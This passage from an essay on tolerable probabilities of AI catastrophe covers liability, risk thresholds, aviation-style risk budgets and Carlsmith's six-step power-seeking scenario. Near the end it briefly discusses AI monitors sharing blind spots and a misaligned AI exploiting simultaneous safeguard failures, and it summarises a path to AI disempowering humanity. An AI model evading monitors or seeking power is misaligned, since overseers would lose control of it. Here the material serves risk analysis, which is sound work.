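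He therefore prefers strict liability to negligence, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* he compares developers to people who use dynamite or keep tigers, who must pay for the damage even if they were careful. Shavell's result favours negligence for firms with few assets, but only if a court can say what proper care would have been, which it often could not do for frontier AI.

Liability also covers harms that people already suffer. US lawsuits over generative AI, on issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, rose nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher. A safety agency that watched only for engineered pandemics would not help these claimants. Trout adds that measures against severe but insurable disasters should also reduce the existential risks that resemble them. For example, better containment of test systems protects companies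 like Hugging Face and might one day prevent a worse disaster.

How much this overlap reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on which harms the firm spends money to prevent. Suppose the trillion-dollar firm also does $10 billion of ordinary harm a year and pays for all of it. Ordinary accidents then cost it ten times its expected liability for the catastrophe, although the catastrophe accounts for eighty times as much expected harm as the accidents do. The firm will work hard to prevent the accidents, but it will reduce the risk of catastrophe only to the extent that the same precautions work against both.

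## How the tolerable probability falls as the possible loss grows

If liability can't make a firm take enough care to prevent the largest losses, someone else has to decide what probability of such a loss is tolerable. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposes, as a rule of thumb, that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He hoped the title would catch on as a slogan, as "correlation is not causation" has.

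Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial from the summer of 2023, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering and suggested that it suits technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Price objects that the editors could not have had the expertise to rule out the risk, since leading researchers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley took it seriously. He doesn't argue that the warnings are correct, but he thinks regulators have to deal with present and future harms together.

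Price's main argument is that the burden of proof should fall on people who dismiss an existential risk, even when they are experts, because wrongly dismissing such a risk would be far worse than wrongly worrying about one. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Each sets its burden of proof according to which mistake is worse.

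Price's argument is a persuasive reason to study an unlikely disaster, since a government can pay a few dozen people to do that without stopping anything. It is less persuasive as a case for halting a useful technology, because people would lose the benefits, just as an unnecessary heart operation can harm a patient. A risk can be too large to ignore and still be worth taking. The British nuclear bands set the threshold for action 100 times higher than the threshold for attention, whereas Price uses a single "bar" for both.

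### The airline benchmark

Price proposes 1 in 10 million as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. The figure comes from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price chooses aviation because he wants a much safer comparison than the Space Shuttle. The Shuttle's managers told the inquiry into the *Challenger* disaster that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed put the real figure near 1 in 100 launches.

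Price's comparison with air travel is crude mainly because the losses are so different. A 1 in 10 million chance of a crash that kills 150 people has an expected loss of 0.000015 deaths per flight. The same chance of human extinction has an expected loss of 800 deaths, some 50 million times as many. By Price's own rule, the tolerable probability of extinction should therefore be far lower than the airlines' figure. Even the aviation limit that Koessler and colleagues cite, one in a billion per flight-hour, is lower than that figure, at 1 in 500 million for a two-hour flight.

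The airline benchmark is also a risk per flight. Airlines make more than 36 million flights a year, and people go on flying after each accident. Price doesn't say what would count as one flight for AI. If it is the release of a new frontier model, and companies release 50 a year, the benchmark allows a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 200,000. If it is the whole development of AI over the next 75 years, the benchmark allows a yearly risk of 1 in 750 million.

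For one person, though, the benchmark has a clear meaning, since a single exposure would be about as dangerous as a single flight. Suppose that all 8 billion people took one flight each, in aircraft with 150 seats. About five aircraft would crash, killing about 800 people. Price's benchmark is like putting all 8 billion on the same aircraft. The expected number of deaths is still 800, but either everyone lives or everyone dies. We can't judge from expected loss alone whether that makes the gamble worse.

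### What expected loss implies

The simplest derivation of the rule starts from a fixed allowance. Suppose that society will tolerate an expected loss of *L* deaths a year from some activity, and that the activity can fail in only one way, killing *N* people with yearly probability *p*. Then *p* × *N* may not exceed *L*, so

*p* ≤ *L* / *N*.

If *L* is one death a year, the tolerable probability is 1 in 80 for an accident that kills 80 people, 1 in 80,000 for one that kills 80,000, and 1 in 800 million for one that kills a tenth of humanity. Each tenfold increase in the loss cuts the tolerable probability to a tenth.

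In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) applied this reasoning to a new particle collider at Brookhaven, near New York. In 1999 some people feared that the collider might create "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars, and two teams of physicists used this evidence to calculate an upper limit on the risk.

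One team's main estimate put the chance of the collider killing everyone at no more than 1 in 50 million over its ten-year life, a limit the team called "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied this by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. On some assumptions, the other team could rule out only risks above about 1 in 10,000, equivalent to 600,000 expected deaths. It described this as a comfortable margin, but withdrew the comment after Kent objected. Both figures were upper bounds, and on current theory the true risk is zero, so the episode is little evidence about the danger of colliders, but it shows that able scientists can judge a probability without considering the size of the loss.

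The physicist who led the safety panel at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent replies that obviously no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people, and he argues that a gamble with the same expected loss is at least as bad.

The formula gives a tolerable probability for each possible loss only after someone chooses *L*. Kent bases his choice on British nuclear waste policy, which he interprets as rejecting any risk above 1 in a million a year of killing about five people. That makes *L* five millionths of a death a year, and the tolerable yearly chance of killing everyone about 1 in a million billion (10^15). But few people benefit much from a single waste store, so it makes sense to allow very few deaths from it. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people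 a year worldwide, and no country has given up cars. Accepting the same expected loss from AI would mean tolerating a 1 in 670 chance each year of 800 million deaths.

People have rarely named such a limit in advance. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped if the chance of a bomb setting off a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so a chance of three in a million meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, which he was apparently ready to risk for the war effort. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, thought Compton had made the figure up and that it greatly overstated the risk.

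### F-N curves

Real installations can have accidents of many sizes, and engineers show them together on an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows *F*, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. Both scales are logarithmic, with each step marking a tenfold increase. A regulator can draw a limit line on the graph and require the curve to stay below it. Koessler and colleagues mention such diagrams as one way of drawing risk thresholds for AI.

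A limit line usually has the form

*F*(*N*) = *C* / *N*^α.

Here *C* is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α is the steepness of the line. The TU Delft engineering textbook *Safety Standards* adds that a line may have cut-offs, such as a number of deaths beyond which no frequency is acceptable. The course text *Flood risk evaluation* calls a line with α = 1 risk-neutral, because an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare. With α = 2 it must be a hundred times as rare, which makes the line risk-averse.

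Britain's published criterion sets a frequency limit for only one level of loss. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if the accident's estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. HSE took the figure from the chemical and fuel installations on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The criterion is still part of HSE's framework. In June 2025, HSE said it was republishing the framework online and did not intend to change its principles.

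The line has to pass through that point, so with α = 1, *C* is 50/5,000, or 0.01. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, assumed the same slope. At 800 million deaths, this line would set the limit at 0.01 divided by 800 million, or 1 in 80 billion a year. A line through the same point with α = 2 would set it at about 1 in 1.3 billion billion. The Dutch criterion for industrial sites has α = 2 and *C* = 0.001. Even at 50 deaths, it is 500 times stricter than HSE's, and Risktec's *Societal risk criteria* questions the merits of such a restrictive rule.

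The table applies these starting points to an event that kills 800 million people.

| Starting point | Weight on large accidents | Tolerable yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths equal to world road traffic | Proportional | 1 in 670 |
| One expected death a year | Proportional | 1 in 800 million |
| HSE limit for one industrial site | Proportional | 1 in 80 billion |
| Kent's reading of nuclear waste policy | Proportional | 1 in 160 trillion |
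| HSE limit for one industrial site | Extra (α = 2) | 1 in 1.3 billion billion |
| Dutch limit for one industrial site | Extra (α = 2) | 1 in 640 billion billion |

This range is too wide to serve as a standard. An annual probability of 1 in 80 billion would allow, on average, one such event in nearly six times the age of the universe. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Applying it to AI means extrapolating from 50 deaths to 800 million. The criterion also covers a single site, and there is no obvious way to count the AI industry's "sites".

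Some physicists at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a different starting point, which Kent calls the asteroid test. Under this test, an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. An asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might exterminate humanity, so the yearly risk of extinction is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Kent disagrees with the test, because an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. For scale, a limit of 1 in 80 billion for AI is about a hundred times lower than the asteroid risk humans have always lived with.

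The extrapolation may still be useful because it can expose an inconsistency. Suppose someone accepts both HSE's limit for a chemical works and a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that AI kills 800 million people. Measured by expected deaths, the second limit is 8 million times looser. Larger benefits could justify the difference, but if the chemical works is worth £100 million a year to the public, AI would have to be worth £800 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy.

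### Whether a global loss deserves extra weight

Kent argues that losing *N* lives is at least *N* times as bad as losing one, and he compares this with insurance. People pay more in premiums than they expect to get back because a large loss hurts them disproportionately. The comparison is weaker than it looks. Losing a second $100,000 hurts a person more than losing the first because they have less money left, but the thousandth victim of an accident loses no more than the first victim did.

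Giving large accidents extra weight can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a safety budget can prevent either ten separate deaths a year or a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, which is one expected death a year. A planner who follows the α = 2 line treats the accident as a million times as bad as a single death, so she scores preventing it at 1,000 and preventing the ten deaths at 10. She protects against the accident, and nine more people die each year on average than if she had prevented the separate deaths. HSE dropped explicit extra weighting from its preferred measure after research questioned it, and told its inspectors to use expected deaths.

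These objections work for accidents of ordinary size, which leave the rest of society intact. After a dam bursts, the rest of the country sends doctors, food and engineers. If a tenth of humanity died within a few years, much less outside help would be available, and the survivors might lose the institutions they needed for recovery. Past some size, each further death makes matters worse for the survivors. That is a reason to bend the line downwards at hundreds of millions of deaths, but not to give extra weight to an accident that kills 50 people.

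*The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015) explains why recovery from a global catastrophe might fail. Scientific progress depends on enough researchers with skills they can teach only in person, students to learn from them, people who can turn discoveries into technology, and institutions that support them. A catastrophe could hit the few regions where all of these exist. Science might then stall for decades, long enough for a second disaster to strike or for an authoritarian power to entrench itself. The survivors might also use up the fossil fuels they would need to industrialise again.

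Past catastrophes give little evidence about whether civilisation would recover from a future one. The 1918 influenza killed 3–5% of the world's population and the Second World War 2–4%, and neither halted progress for long. The Black Death killed a much larger share, but it came before there was rapid progress to interrupt. Beckstead guesses that civilisation would probably recover from hundreds of millions of deaths, though he sees no way to be confident. He also considers whether a catastrophe might help in the long run, by serving as a warning or by giving societies time to mature before they build more dangerous technology. He judges these benefits smaller than the harms but admits he would struggle to justify this formally.

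Extinction differs from even the worst recoverable disaster because it leaves nobody to learn from it and prevents all later lives. Kent roughly estimates that extinction would prevent 10^17 lives if 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, each for a century. That is 10 million times the number of people in his calculation who would die at once. Including these future lives lowers his tolerable probability from 1 in 10^15 to 1 in 10^22 a year. In support, he notes that British radiation policy already requires at least equal protection for future people.

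However, that policy protects people who will exist, and the dispute is about people who never will. Kent concedes that it is hard to say who is harmed if they are never born. He suggests asking whether the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of almost everyone. Anyone who thinks so is giving great weight to future lives, since the number of immediate deaths is nearly the same. Others can still accept the rest of the argument for precaution, but with 8 billion lives at stake instead of 10^17. For most hazards, the weight given to future lives matters less because a partial catastrophe is much more likely than extinction, though Beckstead thinks AI may be the exception.

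### When tiny probabilities take over

With stakes of 10^17 lives, the formula starts to give strange results. Suppose a crank claims that a new breakfast cereal will end the human race, and a food regulator gives this a probability of 1 in 10^16. The expected loss is ten lives, more than enough to keep most foods off the market. If the regulator lowers the probability, the crank can raise the expected loss again by describing a longer and more populous future, so the formula seems able to justify any precaution.

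Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for an enormous reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is lying. But however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough that the expected gain exceeds the contents of the wallet. Fanaticism is the general view that, however small the chance of winning a prize, a large enough prize makes that chance better than a modest certain gain.

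Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas later used a chain of choices to explain why fanaticism is hard to reject. The first choice is between saving one life for certain and a 99% chance of saving a thousand. Most people would take the gamble. Each further step reduces the probability by 1% of its current value and multiplies the lives by a thousand. After 2,300 steps, the chance of saving anybody is about 1 in 11 billion. If every step is an improvement, and improvements add up, that last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. To avoid this conclusion, a person must either refuse some step, giving up a thousandfold gain to avoid a slight drop in probability, or deny that a series of improvements makes things better overall.

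In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in climate policy, which he called the dismal theorem. Economists commonly assume that the value of an extra dollar to people is proportional to 1/*c*^η, where *c* is their consumption and η measures how quickly the value rises as consumption falls. With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. How much society should sacrifice today to make the worst cases slightly better depends on the average of 1/*c*^η over all possible outcomes.

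That average may be infinite. If each further tenfold fall in consumption is a thousand times less probable than the one before, each adds only a tenth as much to the average as the last, and the total is finite. But if each is only ten times less probable, each adds ten times more, and the total is infinite. A distribution is fat-tailed when probability falls this slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman argued that ignorance produces fat tails even where the true distribution may not have them, because scientists have to estimate the spread of outcomes as well as their average, and they cannot rule out a very wide spread from a finite record. On these assumptions, society should give up almost everything today for a tiny improvement in the worst cases. Weitzman did not recommend that, but concluded that the results of a cost-benefit analysis may depend mainly on how the analyst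 treats the extremes.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra dollar must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the average is finite and ordinary analysis works. He also objected that a society with such preferences would spend any amount to reduce even a tiny chance of complete ruin, which no real society does. This is a strong reason to reject the infinite result, and Weitzman accepted that putting a finite value on human survival would remove it. But his practical warning still holds, because the recommended policy depends on the value the analyst chooses. If most of the expected loss from AI lay in events that have never happened, evidence about ordinary failures would be of little help in estimating it.

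One way to answer the mugger is to ignore every probability below some floor. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. With that floor, a nuclear regulator would ignore risks below 1 in 10,000, which is where the British bands start to require every reasonably practicable improvement. A floor of one in a quadrillion would preserve ordinary safety engineering and still dismiss the cereal, but nobody has a principled reason for choosing that figure over another. Whether a risk falls below the floor also depends on the period used to measure it. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is well below Buffon's floor when stated per day.

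Bounded value works better. If no outcome can count as worse than the loss of, say, 10 billion lives, the cereal's expected loss falls to a millionth of a life and the regulator can ignore it. The cap also removes Kent's 1 in 10^22 figure but keeps his 1 in 10^15. Losses beyond the cap count for nothing, which people who care about the distant future find unacceptable. The cap makes very little difference to people who answered "no" to Kent's question.

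The possible benefits can also be vast. A collider has some tiny chance of leading to a discovery that saves billions of future lives, and so might advanced AI. Kent allows that this could offset some of the risk. Anyone who counts remote possibilities of disaster must, to be consistent, also count remote possibilities of rescue, and the difference between two such guesses gives little guidance. Kent is less persuaded by the objection that strict limits would halt science. He says that more theory and a series of cautious preliminary experiments could have substantially lowered the upper limit on the collider's estimated risk, and that people could reconsider a consistent policy if it proved impossible.

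Advocates of precaution for AI often reply that the mugging is irrelevant because they don't think the risk is tiny. If the chance of losing 800 million people were 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss would be 800,000 deaths a year, two-thirds of the number killed on the world's roads. That would be serious even without future generations or extra weighting, and HSE already regulates chemical sites over smaller probabilities. The reply is sound if evidence about AI supports the probability, which can't be inferred from the size of the possible loss. An advocate who argues instead that "even one in a trillion would be too much" is open to the mugging again.

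## How several unlikely risks can make a large total

An advocate of precaution can argue that the risk from AI is far above one in a trillion without naming any single disaster that is likely. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt says that AI could have bad effects in a few ways, each "individually unlikely but not implausible". He argues that the total risk might still be large, especially if there are risks that nobody has identified yet. He adds that several "near-misses" are a reason to investigate more closely, because they may point to "some underlying principle that makes AI risk-laden".

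Steinhardt uses "near-misses" for the risks on his list, from cyber-attacks to opaque systems, none of which is likely on its own. He could therefore count several of them in 2015, when no AI system had come close to causing a catastrophe. Safety engineers normally use the term for an accident that almost happened, such as two airliners passing within a hundred metres of each other, and Weil's punitive damages depend on near misses of that kind.

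### The chance of at least one disaster

Steinhardt gives no probabilities, so any calculation has to supply its own. Let the risks have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on over some period, and suppose that they are independent, meaning that one disaster makes the others neither more nor less likely. The chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

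*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

If five independent risks each have a 3% chance of happening this century, the chance of escaping all five is 0.97⁵, or 85.9%. That leaves a 14.1% chance of at least one disaster, about 1 in 7. Someone who looks at the risks one at a time may dismiss each 1-in-33 chance.

The chance of at least one disaster depends on how the risks are related. If five risks of 3% each exclude one another, for instance because the first disaster would end AI development, the total is their sum, 15%. If they always occur together, the total is only 3%. These are the limits because the total can never be larger than the sum of the risks or smaller than the largest one.

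The table adds the assumption that each disaster would kill ten million people, Bostrom and Ćirković's upper marker.

| How the five risks are related | Chance of at least one disaster | Average deaths if disaster strikes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| They exclude one another | 15% | 10 million | 1.5 million |
| They are independent | 14.1% | 10.6 million | 1.5 million |
| They always occur together | 3% | 50 million | 1.5 million |

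Expected deaths are the same in every row. When disasters tend to happen together, they strike on fewer occasions but do more harm each time, so a low chance of "at least one" is not very reassuring. Extinction is different because it can happen only once. If each of the five disasters would kill everybody, the expected loss in the top row would be five times that in the bottom row.

Risks that nobody has identified also add to the total, and even a careful list like the one in Steinhardt's 2015 essay can miss something important. He mentions synthetic biology only to say that AI would be harder to control, because it doesn't rely on specific raw materials. AI developers now test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, which could kill ten million people but isn't among his five risks. If his list left out three risks of 3% each, the total for eight independent risks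 would be 21.6%. But the number of missing risks is a guess, and a high enough guess would make any total alarming.

### Shared causes and what the near-misses suggest

Real risks are usually partly correlated. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI companies end up in a reckless race to release new systems. Each of the five risks has an 11% chance of happening if there is a race and a 1% chance if there isn't, so each still has a 3% chance overall. The chance of at least one disaster is 44.2% with a race and 4.9% without one, or 12.8% overall.

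The shared cause lowers the total slightly, from 14.1% to 12.8%, but it makes a much larger difference to what is worth doing. If engineers completely solved one of the five problems, the total would fall to 10.6%. If governments prevented the race, it would fall to 4.9%, even with all five problems unsolved. A shared cause also means that evidence about one risk is evidence about the others. Someone who learned for certain that the race was on should more than triple their estimate of the total.

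People who look for ways AI could cause a disaster should find several if some underlying feature makes AI dangerous, but few if AI is an ordinary technology. The five near-misses are therefore evidence for an underlying feature. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has such a feature, and each near-miss is twice as likely to turn up if it does. The odds start at 1 to 9 and double five times to 32 to 9, a probability of 78%.

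That large change depends almost entirely on the figure of two. People who look for possible global disasters will find some for almost any powerful technology, and one could easily list five for the internet or synthetic biology. If each near-miss is only 1.1 times as likely to turn up when AI has the dangerous feature, all five together raise the probability from 10% to 15%. The calculation also assumes that the five findings are independent evidence, but ideas that occurred to one person, or circulated among friends, are not fully independent. A fair test would have equally motivated people look for disasters from several technologies and compare their lists. Without such a test, the near-misses give a reason to investigate, as Steinhardt claims, but do not support much more than that.

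He doesn't say what the underlying principle might be. The nearest candidates in his essay are four reasons why AI may be harder to control than other engineered systems:

- It may act like an agent, choosing among so many possible actions that people can't foresee how it will pursue a goal.
- It may learn fast enough that people have no time for the usual trial and error.
- It will act in an open-ended domain, where nobody has a short list of properties that guarantee safety.
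- It acquires knowledge more easily than values, because a system with false beliefs will notice its wrong predictions, but nothing in the world need ever correct a system with the wrong goals.

These would explain mis-optimization and opaque systems well, but not the rest of his list. A government that uses autonomous weapons, or a gang that uses AI for cyber-attacks, may have perfect control of its machines and do harm on purpose. Unemployment comes from systems that do exactly what their owners want. If one feature lies behind all five, it is probably something broader, such as AI's ability to let a few people do cheaply what used to take the labour and consent of many. That feature is also the source of most of AI's benefits, so engineers can't simply remove it.

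### Adding up years and developers

Small yearly risks add up in the same way as small risks from different routes to catastrophe. If AI has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance over 50 years is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or 9.5%. It passes 50% after about 350 years.

How the yearly risk changes over time matters more than its starting value. Suppose it starts at 0.2% and halves every ten years as people learn to handle the technology. The total risk over 50 years is then 3.8%, and it stays below 4% over any longer period. If the yearly risk instead doubles every ten years from the same start, as systems become more capable, the total over 50 years is 47%. So a precaution that makes the risk decline steadily can be worth more than one that cuts it once and leaves it constant.

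Risks from separate developers also add up. If six companies each have a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes one is 3.0% in a year and 26% over ten years. Yet each company could truthfully tell its directors that its own chance of causing a disaster this year was only 1 in 200.

The same arithmetic applies to decisions to release a dangerous system. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes how, when any member of a group can act for all of them, the member most optimistic about the results effectively makes the decision. If six developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a system to be safe, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 47%.

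Adding up the risk from each developer is less reliable than it looks, for two reasons. First, the companies hire from the same pool of researchers and train their systems by similar methods, so their mistakes will often coincide, and the total will be somewhat lower than if they were independent. Second, the risk may not depend on the number of companies. If six firms merged and the new firm built the same number of systems under the same pressure, the total risk would change little, but the calculation would count one developer instead of six. The risk per developer is a useful figure only if somebody has worked out what the risk depends on, which could be the number of systems, the computing power behind them, or how many people use them.

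### How aviation divides a total

Engineers often deal with combined risks by working backwards. They decide on a total they can accept and divide it among the hazards. The limit for a failure that prevents an aircraft from landing safely, one in a billion per flight-hour, comes from a division of this kind. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European regulator's rules for large aeroplanes, includes the derivation:

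1. Historical evidence showed about one serious accident per million hours of flight from operational and airframe-related causes.
2. Failures of the aeroplane's systems, such as its hydraulics and electrics, accounted for about a tenth of these accidents. That is one in ten million hours, and a new design should do no worse.
3. An aeroplane has about 100 possible failure conditions that could be catastrophic.
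4. An equal share of the total for each of them is one in a billion per hour.

EASA says that regulators assumed the figure of 100 "arbitrarily". Without that figure, no one could tell whether a design met the target until they had analysed all the aeroplane's systems together. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American regulator, traces the method to Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators first set a limit on the combined risk of all catastrophic failures. They found adding up every hazard onerous and somewhat impractical, so they divided the limit among the hazards instead.

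A large fleet shows why the share has to be so small. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours before they retire, the fleet flies 60 million hours. A failure condition at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour would occur 0.06 times on average, so it would probably never happen. A hundred such conditions would cause six accidents on average. An engineer who judged each condition separately could approve all 100, correctly expecting that any given one would probably never occur.

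The division works whether or not the 100 conditions are independent, because the total probability can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities. Independence matters when engineers rely on two safeguards not to fail at the same time. EASA requires that no single failure, however improbable, cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe needs at least two failures together, and engineers multiply their probabilities. If two hydraulic systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour and are independent, both fail together once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of these failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a maintenance error repeated on each, the double failure happens once in 10 million hours. That is 1,000 times as often and would use up the entire budget for the aircraft.

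A common cause lowers the chance that at least one of several alternative routes leads to disaster, but it raises the chance that all the safeguards fail together. The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and recommends separate studies to check it. Engineers look at equipment installed close together, outside events such as a burst tyre or a bird strike that could damage several systems, and design or manufacturing errors common to supposedly separate parts.

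The American regulator, the FAA, also warns against relying on the numbers alone. Its figures apply only to hazards that engineers can control statistically, and they are not targets for the accident rate. A calculated probability of one in a billion doesn't satisfy the rule if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed with them, under strict rules against single failures, have proved acceptably safe in service.

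### What a risk budget for AI would look like

Suppose the world's governments agreed to limit the total chance that AI kills ten million people to 1 in 100,000 a year, which is an expected loss of 100 deaths a year. They could reserve half of that chance for routes to such a disaster that nobody has identified, leaving 1 in 200,000 for the known ones. With five known routes, each would get 1 in 1 million a year. Split equally among six developers, that would be 1 in 6 million per developer for each route. If a developer released four models a year, the limit for one model and one route would be 1 in 24 million.

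Nobody can measure a risk that small for an AI model. Aviation regulators based their total on a record of real accidents, which AI lacks, and asked only that new aircraft do no worse. After some years of flying, they could also tell whether the shares had been about right. If an AI budget kept the risk of a global catastrophe to 1 in 100,000 a year, there would almost certainly be no catastrophe in anyone's lifetime to check the shares against.

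A limit on total risk becomes harder to meet as the industry grows. Aviation's limit is set per flight hour, so if people fly twice as much, the rule allows twice as many accidents. For a global catastrophe, the limit has to hold for the whole world each year, however much people use AI. If six developers already shared the whole limit and a seventh entered the market, each of the six would have to give up part of its share, or the seventh could have none. Some governments limit pollution this way, by fixing a total and letting companies trade permits, but inspectors can measure a chimney's emissions much more directly than they can measure the risk an AI developer adds.

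The routes also don't divide neatly among companies. A terrorist might use one developer's model to plan an attack and another's to write the software, and no single developer causes mass unemployment. Equal shares would probably also be wasteful, since it makes sense to reduce whichever risks are cheapest to reduce until the next reduction costs the same on every route.

The rule against single failures would carry over to AI more easily than the numbers, because a developer could follow it without knowing any probabilities. Under this rule, preventing a catastrophe would never depend on a single filter, monitor or employee. Showing that the safeguards were independent would be the hard part. If a developer uses one copy of a model to watch another copy for dangerous behaviour, the two may share a blind spot, much like hydraulic systems with the same faulty valve.

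Deliberate attack makes this worse. EASA considers outside events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but expressly excludes sabotage. Unlike lightning, a hacker will look for a moment when both backups are out of order, and so might a capable AI system whose objectives conflicted with its owner's. Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards is a sound way to estimate the risk of accidents, but it can make a system look far safer than it is against an intelligent opponent.

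### Steps in a chain lower the total

The discussion so far has given each route to catastrophe a single probability. Most routes need several things to go wrong in sequence, and the more steps a route has, the less likely it is. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks one route into six steps and gives each a rough probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The route involves AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or business strategy. The table shows the six probabilities and their running product.

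| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that seek it but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
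| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By Carlsmith's figures, none of the six steps is far-fetched and four are more likely than not, yet the chance that all six happen is about 5%. Someone who heard only the story, in which each step sounds believable, might well have guessed higher.

The product is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If each of the first five figures were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 12%. When Carlsmith entered low and high estimates for every step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

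Carlsmith also discusses reasons to distrust estimates made this way. When people estimate the probability of a later step, they find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier ones have happened. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage through seeking power, then developers must have failed to solve the problem and governments must have failed to heed the warnings, so the next step should look more likely than it does today. Forgetting this makes the product too small. People may also hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so a longer list of steps tends to produce a lower total whatever the facts are. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith checked for it by compressing his argument into three steps of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He admitted that the check was weak because he was used to thinking in terms of the original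 six steps.

His 5% is a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he describes, because such a catastrophe could happen without all the steps being true. For example, scientists with no strong incentive might build a dangerous system out of curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like this. He does not count scenarios in which people use obedient AI systems to do harm.

A full estimate therefore multiplies the probabilities of the steps along each route, then combines the results across routes. If five independent routes each have six steps, and every step has a 50% chance, each route has a probability of 1.6% and the total is 7.6%. If every step has a 70% chance, each route has a probability of 12% and the total is 47%. Two people who differ modestly about the individual steps can disagree greatly about the total, which may explain some of the disagreement about AI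 risk among people who have read the same arguments.

Chains and alternatives also call for different precautions. Breaking any one link stops a chain, and halving the probability of any link halves the probability of the whole chain. To reduce the total risk from several routes, people have to work on each route or address a cause that the routes share. Carlsmith's fourth step is an example of a link that people might break. He expects a good number of warning shots before any failure on the scale of a trillion dollars, so this step requires that people see them and don't respond adequately.

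### How a list affects the estimate

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave a reason to distrust sums over long lists in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. On their theory, each description *A* has a degree of support *s*(*A*), roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. When people compare it with an alternative *B*, they judge its probability to be

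*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

A list of specific cases usually brings more to mind than a general name for the same cases, so people judge the list to be more probable. In one experiment, participants gave an average probability of 58% that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. Others judged the components separately, and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes. These add up to 73%, although they cover the same deaths.

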